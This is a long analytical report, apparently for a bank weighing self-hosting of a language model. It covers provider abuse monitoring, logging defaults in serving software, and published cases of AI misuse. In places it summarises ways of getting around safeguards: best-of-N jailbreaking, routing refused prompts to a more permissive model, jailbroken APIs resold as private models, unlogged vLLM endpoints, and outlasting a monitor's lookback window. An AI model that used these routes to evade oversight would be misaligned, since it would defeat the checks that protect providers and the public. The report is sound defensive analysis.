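OpenAI can also, after written notice, make particular models unavailable to a particular customer under ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. Under one fallback, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its infrastructure, and no human reviews them unless the law requires it. Under a stricter one, for cases of severe risk, OpenAI's staff can read whatever its classifiers flag. The bank therefore needs to check its terms for each model, including any it adopts later.

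### Who has the better argument

The argument for retention is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's plainest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asking about remote access or what security tools can detect. Pogorelec cites a case Anthropic reported in September, in which an attacker targeted about 50 organizations with an AI agent that handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

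The risk of stolen credentials is the part of the argument most relevant to an honest bank. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, and a provider that stores no traffic has little to compare them with.

The two companies agreed on this problem but disagreed about the solution. Their agreement is some evidence that the problem is real, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to tell customers that ZDR was perfectly safe. Instead, it said that its existing ZDR checks examine each interaction separately and that some serious risks appear only across several interactions.

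Neither announcement gives figures for how much more misuse a provider finds when it keeps the text. Anthropic also hasn't explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues only for storing data for a meaningful period, and that it has not disclosed how far back the new system looks. An attacker could hide by spreading the work over a longer period than the system reviews.

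Customers in regulated industries mostly accepted the security argument but had trouble with an outside company holding their data. A bank that lets Anthropic store its prompts may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on how it audits sensitive records. Legal limits on who may read the material are harder to get around. If the corporate lending team asks Claude to summarize papers about an unannounced takeover, an Anthropic reviewer who opened that conversation would be reading inside information, whereas the bank has staff who are cleared to see it.

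These objections are strong, but there is limited evidence of how widely customers share them. Anthropic consulted very large companies with an interest in the outcome and published their praise alongside its announcement.

The providers argued convincingly that detecting misuse requires a record of past activity, but much less convincingly that they have to keep that record themselves. The best evidence against the second claim is that Anthropic, less than three months after the June rule, announced a system that doesn't require Anthropic to keep a copy.

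Customer-held logs still have drawbacks, some of which affect other people. With the new safeguards, Anthropic's staff can't review the stored conversations and the company does not use them to train classifiers, so an attack on one customer does less to help protect the others. If the employee finds a new way to disguise the login page, the bank may learn about it, but the next target's provider may not. It is also unclear how well either system can compare traffic across customers, which is how Anthropic found the distillation campaigns.

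CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who says that ZDR also shifts the work of investigating misuse to the customer. He describes OpenAI's version as misuse detection that protects privacy, but warns that it doesn't replace the customer's own forensic record. The bank must keep logs that its investigators can use and employ people to answer the alerts.

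Gogia thinks such a system can clearly be built, and that the hard part is verifying it. The provider's software has to read a conversation to judge whether it is dangerous, so the bank has to trust that only that software reads it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technical ways to support that trust. Confidential computing protects data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it, and remote attestation lets an outsider check what software the machine is running. Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the program that the customer had agreed to trust.

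### What the bank would lose from each starting point

Help Net Security quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, on the appeal of Anthropic's design: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." An organization that self-hosts usually has custody of any logs it keeps, but it loses the provider's detection.

With the new designs, the bank may no longer need to self-host if its only objection to the API is that the provider stores its prompts. The designs don't help if the bank's rules forbid prompts from leaving its own machines, because the provider still has to process them. They also don't lower costs or stop an API from refusing legitimate security work.

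A bank using one of the new designs has more detection to lose than a bank on ordinary ZDR. It is also better prepared to move, because it already has storage for the logs and people who answer alerts. The table covers a bank that moves all its traffic and installs no monitoring of its own. In every row, the bank would also lose the provider's scan for child abuse images.

| The bank's terms today | What it would lose by self-hosting | What it already has to do itself |
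|---|---|---|
| Default logging | All six functions, including up to 30 days of stored text and the provider's investigators | Enforce its own internal rules |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Screening of each request, comparison based on account and usage data, and enforcement by the provider | Watch its own users and keep any record of what they typed |
| Ordinary ZDR | The same as under modified abuse monitoring | The same, with less data stored at the provider to fall back on |
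| Anthropic's standard 30-day retention for Covered Models | All six functions, with human review mainly of flagged conversations | Enforce its own internal rules |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Screening, OpenAI's search for patterns across requests, and enforcement based on the type and severity of alerts | Store the logs and investigate alerts |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | Screening, the automated search for patterns and stolen credentials, and enforcement by the provider | Store the logs, investigate alerts and decide what to do about the employee |

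## What a self-hosted deployment records

Under the newer contracts, the provider's system logs the bank's prompts and responses to storage the bank owns. A bank that runs its own model has to log them with its own software. By default, most of the common programs record that a request happened but leave out its text.

The employee signs in through the bank's identity system and types a request into an application, such as a chat window or a coding assistant. The application sends the request to a gateway, which checks a key and passes the request to the serving software, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. LiteLLM, described in its *Getting Started with UI Logs*, is an open-source gateway. For serving, the bank would probably choose vLLM or SGLang, open-source programs built to handle many users at once, rather than Ollama, a simpler program that people often run on a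 laptop. Many monitoring tools use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* applies the standard to language models.

### What each layer keeps by default

| Software | What it records by default | Text of prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | A list of web requests, and statistics on load and speed | Only if an administrator turns it on |
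| SGLang | No request contents; performance metrics need a separate setting | Only if an administrator turns it on |
| Ollama | A server log for troubleshooting | The troubleshooting guide doesn't cover this |
| LiteLLM | Cost, token counts, key, team, and whether the request succeeded | Only if an administrator turns it on |
| OpenTelemetry | Model names, token counts and durations | Only if an administrator turns it on |

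The identity system records who signed in, when, and usually from which device, but prompts don't pass through it. Applications differ in what they record. GitLab is a platform for software developers, and according to its *Logs for self-hosted models*, its AI features write prompts and responses to a file on the customer's own server if the customer hosts the gateway and an administrator has turned on data collection.

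To log the full text of prompts and outputs in vLLM, an administrator has to turn on request logging, turn on output logging, and set the log level to DEBUG. At the ordinary INFO level, request logging records only an ID, the request's settings and the name of any adapter, a small add-on that changes how the model behaves. Intel's *Logging* describes a packaged version of vLLM that writes only warnings and errors by default, so turning on request logging alone would probably add nothing there.

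These defaults also change between versions. vLLM once logged requests unless an administrator disabled it, but a later release turned request logging off by default. In a forum thread, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a user reported that after an upgrade the logs still showed responses but not prompts. The forum's automated assistant replied that the log level had to be DEBUG, which the user had already tried to set. Both wrote the setting as VLLM_LOG_LEVEL, but vLLM's documentation calls it VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL, which may fully explain the missing prompts. The bank can catch this kind of failure by sending a test prompt after every upgrade and looking for its text in the log.

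SGLang can also save whole requests to disk, either in batches of 100 for later replay or when the server crashes. Both features are optional and meant for testing and debugging. If someone turned them on and forgot, the bank would have prompts in files that its log policy doesn't cover.

Ollama keeps its log on the machine where it runs. On a Mac, the log is in a folder inside the user's own account. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from that machine. If an employee installs it on a laptop, the organization's central systems receive no logs from it, and the employee can delete the local log.

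LiteLLM administrators can turn on text storage from a settings page without restarting the gateway. LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings* warns that the logs will include contents only for requests made while the setting was on. So if the bank turns on the setting after it suspects an employee, it can read that employee's future prompts but not the ones that raised the suspicion.

Some tools do record the text. OpenLLMetry, which also produces OpenTelemetry records, captures prompts and responses unless the customer disables this, according to Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings*. Cloudflare's *Logging* describes a commercial gateway whose log entries can include prompts, responses and any action taken to stop a data leak. A bank that uses several of these tools may therefore have full text in one place and only token counts in another.

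### What an investigator needs

Suppose a rival bank complains that a copy of its login page is collecting its customers' passwords, and the evidence points to someone at the example bank. The employee got the page by asking the self-hosted model for a sample sign-in page for a training exercise. The table shows two invented log entries for that request, one resembling what a gateway keeps by default and the other including what an investigator would want.

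| | Entry that can't support an investigation | Entry that can |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 14:02:11 | March 3, 14:02:11 |
| User | Key named "branch-tools" | Staff number 20417, confirmed at sign-on |
| Prompt | 412 tokens | Full text, asking for a page that matches a screenshot and sends the form to an outside address |
| Response | 1,903 tokens, success | Full code of the page |
| Tool calls | Not recorded | Saved the page to a shared drive, with the file path |
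| Model | "bank-chat" | GLM-5.2, fingerprint of the weights file, no adapter |
| Session | None | Conversation 7731, request 30 |
| Retention | No deletion date | Delete on August 30 unless an investigation is open |
| Protection | A row in an ordinary database | Linked to the previous entry, with a copy outside the administrators' control |

The bank can tell from the first entry that a branch employee used the model on March 3, but the entry would look much the same if the employee had asked for help with a spreadsheet.

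Token counts also don't show refusals. A model refuses by returning an ordinary response, so the gateway can count the request as a success. Thirty refused attempts at a login page would appear as thirty short, successful requests, and the bank would miss the pattern that most clearly suggests bad intent.

A user name in the log may not be verified. LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* includes an optional user field that the calling software fills in, so a careless or dishonest application can put any name there. A key shared by 300 branch staff doesn't identify the individual user either. To record a verified name, the gateway needs to take it from the bank's sign-on system. LiteLLM's *v1.59.0* release notes list single sign-on and audit logs under the paid Enterprise product. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists no user field for a model call, so the bank would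 have to add one.

A gateway can't record requests that bypass it. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that the vLLM API key protects only some of the server's web addresses. One unprotected address, /invocations, gives access to the same model. An employee who can reach the server over the bank's internal network could use /invocations without a key and leave nothing in the gateway's log. The guide recommends placing vLLM behind a proxy that blocks every address users don't need and adds its own authentication and logging.

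**Prompt, response and tool calls.** The bank needs the text of both the prompt and the response, for the same reason that providers screen both. When the model works as an agent, the bank also needs the tool calls, because the final message might be only "Done" after the agent has emailed a customer list to an outside address. OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for all of this, but the fields that hold the text are opt-in.

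**Model version.** The model name in a log may not identify the weights that were running. In vLLM, an administrator can choose the name that the server reports, and it can stay the same after someone replaces the weights. If an investigator at a bank wants to know whether a colleague swapped in a version without refusal training, a logged name like "bank-chat" won't help. A fingerprint calculated from the weights file can show whether the file has changed, as long as the bank kept the original's fingerprint for comparison.

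**Session.** An investigator also has to put the thirty requests in order. LiteLLM gives each request a call ID, which helps trace that request through the bank's systems but doesn't connect it to the next one. OpenTelemetry has a conversation ID for linking requests, which software should record when one is available. An application that manages its own chat history may have to add the ID itself.

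LiteLLM deletes old entries only if an administrator sets a retention period. On its default settings, the bank would keep token counts indefinitely but would not keep the text at all, though an investigator needs the text more than the counts.

**Protection against tampering.** The people who run the gateway can usually edit its database, and one of them might be the person under investigation. A common defense is to store a short fingerprint with each entry, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so that altering an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the bank also needs to send copies to storage that a different team controls. The bank should also log changes to the gateway's settings, because an administrator could turn off text storage for ten minutes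 without altering any existing entry.

### How many organizations have these controls

The available figures cover access and policy more than logging. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) studied 600 organizations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the study, and IBM, which sells security products, paid for it.

Of these organizations, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure comes from only about 78 organizations. Of all the breached organizations in the study, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those that had a policy, 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff used without approval, so only about one in eight organizations in the study had a policy and checked regularly.

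Every organization in the study had been breached, so the figures probably make enterprises look worse than they are on average. The figures also cover all kinds of AI, including tools bought from outside companies, so they don't give a rate for self-hosted models. They still give reason to doubt that most organizations log prompts carefully, because controlling who can use a system is a more basic step than keeping a protected record of what each person typed.

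### What the log would cost to store

Storage cost is a weak reason not to log. The estimate below assumes that the example bank handles 100,000 requests on each of 250 working days a year, that a token takes four bytes, and that the bank keeps one uncompressed copy. It also assumes eight kilobytes of other data per request, about seven of them from LiteLLM, which by default copies a model's pricing entry into every row.

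| | Mostly short chats | Many long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt and response together | 2,500 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| Text per day | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| Text per year | 250 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Other data per year | 200 GB | 200 GB |
| Total after one year | 450 GB | 2,200 GB |
| Monthly cost at 2 cents per GB | $9 | $44 |

Three copies would still cost under $150 a month in the heavier case. Software that makes the logs searchable costs more. At $2 per gigabyte ingested, the bank would pay $900 a year for short chats or $4,400 for long documents, which is small compared with the cost of the GPUs.

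The bank can also reduce the volume. In the short-chat case, the copied pricing entries make up 175 of the 450 GB. According to LiteLLM, nothing reads them from the stored rows, and an administrator can leave them out. Chat applications also tend to resend the whole conversation with each new message. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, logging every request in a ten-exchange conversation stores 55,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 10,000. Storing only the new text each time would cut the logged text by more than 80%.

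If the bank's staff began using agents that send 50 requests to finish one task, the number of requests could grow many times over without any increase in staff. Even at ten times the heavier estimate, storage would cost about $440 a month.

### Privacy law and the risk of holding the text

The stronger limits on logging come from the sensitivity of the prompts. Staff paste customer files into them, and some will ask about an illness or a dispute with a manager, so a complete log would be one of the most sensitive collections of text in the bank.

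Data-protection law in the EU and Britain requires employers to have a specific purpose for monitoring staff, collect no more data than that purpose needs, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. If the monitoring poses a high risk to staff, the employer must assess its effects beforehand. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a worker whose employer had read private messages on a work account, finding that Romania's courts had not properly examined whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behavior. US law generally leaves employers more freedom, although New York requires private employers that monitor electronic communications to notify new staff in writing.

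The bank can still log prompts to detect misuse, but these rules make it harder to justify keeping everything forever or letting managers browse the log to see who works slowly. The bank therefore needs to decide the purpose, the retention period and who has access before it starts storing text, and to tell staff what it decided.

Under EU and British law, a customer can ask for the personal data the bank holds about them, which could include logged prompts that mention them by name. If someone stole the log, the bank would normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator. Some financial rules may also require the bank to keep certain records, even if it would prefer to delete them.

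Logging can create a security problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15574* describes a flaw in a gateway component used with vLLM. By default, the component wrote chat text and bearer tokens to its logs, where anyone with permission to read logs could see them. A bearer token is a credential that lets whoever holds it act as its owner. Someone who copied one from the log could send requests in a colleague's name, which would also make the bank's records of who typed what less reliable. LiteLLM masks text that looks like a known kind of credential before storing it, which reduces this risk but leaves a customer's medical details unmasked.

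Deleting the text from one system may leave it in another. Bifrost's *content logging* explains that the gateway has no single switch for removing prompts, because each log destination has its own setting. LiteLLM can exempt a team from text storage, but the exemption covers only its own log, and other connected logging tools still receive the prompts. If the bank promised its corporate lending team that nobody would store their prompts, it would have to check each of those tools.

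An exemption also removes the evidence where the bank may need it most, because the employee who passes the takeover summary to a friend works on the lending team. The bank could instead keep that team's text in a separate encrypted store that investigators can open only with a manager's approval. Microsoft uses a similar approval step for its reviewers. Day-to-day monitoring could then use only token counts and model names.

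Choosing a retention period is harder. A short period limits how much a thief or a prying manager could read, but the prompts may be deleted before anyone complains, as with the providers' 30-day logs.

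## Which models malicious users have been caught using

How much monitoring the bank should rebuild depends partly on how much misuse to expect on a model it runs itself. Published cases are a skewed sample, because most come from companies that monitor their own closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. Anthropic, for example, monitors Claude, so the misuse it finds is of Claude. Hacking victims, security firms and child-protection groups have found other cases, but they often can't tell which model the person used.

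A model's name also isn't enough to determine who could have monitored its use, because an attacker can use the same open-weight model through a hosting company or on a private server.

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's 2026 threat report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons work, biological research and distillation. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

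Anthropic saw all of these operators because they used Claude, but some also ran other models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The finished system writes dossiers on phone numbers with language models that run on the customer's own premises. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but did not affect the installed system.

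In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to build software that ranks an opponent's radars and missile sites as targets, then connected the software to a model the researcher hosted on an internal network. Anthropic does not name the local model in either case.

Some operators used several providers. One platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its requests. Its developer added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. One of the developer's tests failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

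Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company's safeguards are probably part of the reason. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only two weak Claude models, because Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so the report, which ends in August, covers less than three months of its use. Some people may also have switched to other companies' models or downloaded ones because of the safeguards, and Anthropic could not count them there.

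### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's most systematic evidence concerns hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the study mentioned earlier, which covered 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The researchers chose these accounts because their records were detailed enough to show what each user was doing.

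They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques described in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Because the points are added and not multiplied, an account with no known victim can still score highly. The score measures how concerning the use was, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

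| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools | 574 of 832 (69%) |
| Accounts that used it to disguise code or files | 64.7% |
| Accounts that used it to move between machines inside a network | 54 of 832 (6.5%) |
| Accounts that misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 80% |
| Accounts at medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
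| Accounts at medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts whose users moved between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which gives heavy weight to such activity.

Every account in the study used Claude, so the study can't show what share of attackers use open-weight models. It does show that attackers want help with tasks such as writing and disguising code, which they can do on a private server long before there is a victim to notice. An attacker could therefore move much of this work to a self-hosted model without any change visible to outsiders.

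### OpenAI's and Google's cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes selected cases of fraud, social engineering and covert influence. In one, a scam ring that very likely operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's API to run a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot greeted the targets, and human workers then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing them for money. OpenAI estimates that the ring probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the estimate is based mainly on what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify their claims.

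In another case, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger program with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned about these local models only because the user gave ChatGPT the reports to edit.

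Google can draw on more than its own model's traffic because it also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Gemini, Google's model, to research targets, write phishing messages and debug code. Google found no breakthrough in the groups' capabilities. One China-based group used Gemini several days a week, and Google says the model did not comply when the group tried to create forbidden tools.

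The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* shows how little an attack may reveal about the model behind it. Criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a system-administration tool that let them bypass two-factor authentication. Google is highly confident that they used AI to find and exploit the flaw. Their script had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score apparently invented by the model. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini and doesn't name another. It could have been a closed model or an open-weight model, either hosted or run on the criminals' own machines.

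### How long operations ran

Providers publish few figures on how long an operation ran before they stopped it. Anthropic's report gives only a few indications beyond the stolen-key campaigns described earlier. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play fictional people on dating apps, and more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic's figures cover only those two weeks, so the scheme may have run longer.

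Anthropic caught some operations early, including a commercial surveillance product still in its pilot stage, but caught others too late to prevent the main harm. A weapons group in Yemen had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that would keep working without Claude.

Some attacks finish before anyone could review the attacker's account. CyberInsider, summarizing Google's research from the third quarter of 2026, describes a criminal who built and launched a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Screening each request might interrupt an operation like that, but a week-long investigation could only help identify the person afterwards.

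A ban may also fail to stop a determined user, who can move elsewhere or come back. The operator of the life-science platform was back on Claude within days. Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. The example bank has an advantage over a provider here, because an employee who loses access can't simply sign up again under a new name.

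### Evidence from outside the providers

Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that hackers had sent Ukrainian officials malware that prompted an open-weight Qwen model for commands to run on the infected computer. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so a hosting company could have seen the requests even though the model's weights were public.

The closed-model equivalent is PROMPTSPY, Android malware that security company ESET first identified and Google later examined. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini through Google's API and uses the reply to decide where to tap. In both cases investigators could name the model because the malware had to contain the instructions for reaching it. If the hackers had used a model only to write ordinary malware, the finished program might have contained no trace of the model.

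The evidence of self-hosting is much clearer for abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation found that offenders could legally download openly available image models and use them offline, where no one could detect it. It found the images because people shared them, so its figures exclude any that were made and kept private.

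Image models of that period ran on a home computer with a good graphics card, while the largest open-weight language models need several expensive data-center GPUs. The offenders also could not get such images from a well-filtered commercial service. Hackers have more choice because much of what they need, such as ordinary code or a translated email, looks harmless to a filter.

An investigator who knows which service an attacker used can still name the wrong model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showing customers the replies as Kimi's. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some of its users, including engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police.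 Both companies compete with Anthropic, but if the accusation against Moonshot is right, an investigator who found a Kimi account on one of those customers' computers would have named Kimi when the model was Claude.

The cases differ in who ran the model and in how anyone came to find out:

| Case | Model and who ran it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 832 hacking accounts | Claude, run by Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring and investigators |
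| Phone surveillance in Mali | Unnamed models, self-hosted | The developer also used Claude |
| Chinese air-defense targeting software | Claude, plus an unnamed self-hosted model | The developer also used Claude |
| Chinese police influence campaigns | Various models, some self-hosted | An official also used ChatGPT |
| Planned mass attack on an administration tool | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Google found the exploit |
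| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials | Qwen, through Hugging Face's API | Investigators examined the malware |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini, through Google's API | Investigators examined the malware |
| Abuse images on a dark-web forum | Open image models, which users could run offline | Users posted the images |

Investigators learned of all three cases involving self-hosted language models because the operator also used a monitored closed model. An operator who used only self-hosted models would not have appeared in any provider's report.

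### Why closed models still attract attackers

Open-weight models are free to download and can be run without provider monitoring, yet attackers go to considerable trouble to use closed ones. In May, Google described tools that register accounts automatically, get past sign-up checks, and pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one relay. One group tried a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

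One reason is that the best closed models are better at hacking. In mid-2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested open-weight models and found that GLM-5.2 was the strongest. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI's earlier tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a gap of six to ten months.

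Open-weight models lagged furthest behind closed ones on the extended exercises, which are more like a real intrusion. An attacker who wants a model to work through a network with little supervision therefore gains the most from using a closed model. Seven months is also a long lag at the current pace of development, since Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 in about that time.

Much of the misuse already on record doesn't require the newest model, though. Opus 4.5 was the best Claude model generally available until February 2026, near the end of the 832-account study, and GLM-5.2 did at least roughly as well on AISI's tests. Since June 2026, an attacker has therefore been able to download a model about as good at hacking as those most of the banned accounts used. Anthropic also says none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and that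 humans directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

Lawfare, an American publication on national security and law, judged in 2026 that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that such models were already speeding up experts' work. The limit on automation may not last. Even before Opus 4.5 was available, Claude Code carried out many stages of an espionage campaign by itself, as Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers had built software around the model to make this possible, and similar agent frameworks can now be downloaded. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state groups and criminals are increasingly adopting multi-agent systems.

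Distillation may be helping to close the gap. Anthropic accuses Z.ai, the developer of GLM, of collecting Claude's reasoning to train its models and of targeting American models' hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards reportedly led Z.ai to switch from Fable to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire some of Claude's abilities without the filters that Anthropic runs around Claude.

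Closed models are also more convenient. An API user doesn't need to buy GPUs or run a server, and someone who steals an account or abuses a free trial may pay nothing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices suggest strong demand, although providers may also have reduced the supply by closing accounts faster.

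Criminals who want a private model may not get one. In February, Google reported that Xanthorox, a service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial APIs. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services sold under the name WormGPT and concluded that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. It is unknown whether the seller of the Mixtral version hosted it privately.

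Sellers wrap existing models because training a capable one costs a great deal, while adding instructions to ignore a model's rules costs very little, and buyers have no easy way to check. Anthropic found the reverse deception, in which a group sold cheap access to "Claude" but sent the requests to a different model and stole the customers' credentials. A commercial provider can read every prompt sent through a service like Xanthorox, though buyers may believe that nobody is watching. The prompts all arrive under the seller's accounts, however, so it is hard for the provider to tell buyers apart.

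### Visibility bias

Visibility bias is the distortion that arises because misuse is counted mostly where someone is able to watch for it. The number of known cases equals the number of actual cases multiplied by the share that someone detects. Suppose that malicious users carry out 1,000 operations with closed models and another 1,000 with self-hosted ones:

| | Closed models through an API | Self-hosted models |
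|---|---|---|
| Actual operations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 40% | 1% |
| Known cases | 400 | 10 |

In this example, counting only the known cases would suggest that 98% of misuse involves closed models, when the true share is half. The detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the rate for self-hosted models were 0.1%, the same ten known cases would represent 10,000 operations.

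The bias also affects trends within one company. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher in the 832-account study rose from about 33% to 56%, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could explain the whole rise, even if the same malicious accounts were active throughout, if detection improved more for higher-risk accounts than for others.

| | First half | Second half |
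|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk accounts caught, of 500 | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Higher-risk accounts caught, of 500 | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

Better detection alone could have raised the higher-risk share by as much as the study found, with no change in the attackers. But Anthropic's detection of risky accounts would have had to improve by a factor of two and a half in six months. That is a large improvement, so some of the increase is probably real, though the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

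Other findings don't depend on detection rates, because a single confirmed case shows that something happens. State-linked users run local models for surveillance and influence work, and some operators combine them with closed models. Many attackers still want closed models enough to gain access through theft or deception. These findings can't show how many others are satisfied with models they can download, because nobody needs a stolen account to use a free model.

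The published record can't be used to compare misuse between places, so it can't establish that attackers prefer closed models, that they mostly avoid Fable, or that misuse of hosted open-weight models is rare. Cloud companies keep fewer records for hosted open-weight models, so they would find less misuse of them even if there were just as much.

The small number of known misuse cases on self-hosted models is weak evidence that the bank's own model will be safe. None of the cases here involves an employee misusing an employer's self-hosted model against the employer's wishes. No provider could have seen such a case, and an organization that discovered one would have little reason to publish it.

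## Misuse that reaches an organization's own models

Misuse of the bank's own model could come from employees, customers of a product built on the model, outsiders with stolen credentials, strangers who find an unprotected server, or AI agents that exceed their task. Researchers have counted unprotected servers in some detail but have hardly measured misuse by employees, so the source with the largest published numbers isn't necessarily the one the bank should worry about most.

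### Employees

No one seems to have published a count of employees who use an employer's language model for misuse directed outside the organization, whether or not the employer hosts the model. Many employers may not have decided how they would respond to such misuse. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with software companies, none of whose policies specified consequences for employees who broke the rules.

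General insider-threat data helps only a little. Surveys and case collections mostly record harm to the employer, such as stolen files, fraud against the company and accidental data loss. They show that some staff abuse their access, so a bank with 5,000 employees should expect internal breaches of some kind. They can't show how often employees use company systems against outsiders, because the employer may lose nothing and never find out. For example, IBM's study of 600 breached organizations would have left out a company whose only incident was an employee writing scam messages with the company's model, because no company data was lost.

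The bank would also learn slowly from its own records. Suppose it reviewed every prompt for a year and found no outward misuse among its 5,000 staff. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000 staff a year, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people observed. If reviewers would catch only half of cases, the limit rises to 6 in 5,000. Without stored prompts, the bank could conclude almost nothing from a year with no known cases.

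Outward misuse at work is probably rare, because an employee planning a fraud can use a home computer, where requests aren't tied to a staff number. But this holds only while staff believe the bank keeps their prompts and might read them. A capable model that is free for employees to use and has no logging would be more tempting.

If the bank used the model through an API, the provider might warn it about the employee's fifty attempts at a login page. If the model ran on the bank's own server and no analyst found the attempts in the logs, the bank might first learn of them from the rival bank's complaint. The bank's best chance of catching the employee who passed on the takeover summary is its surveillance of suspicious trades, which works the same way wherever the model runs.

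### Customers of a product built on the model

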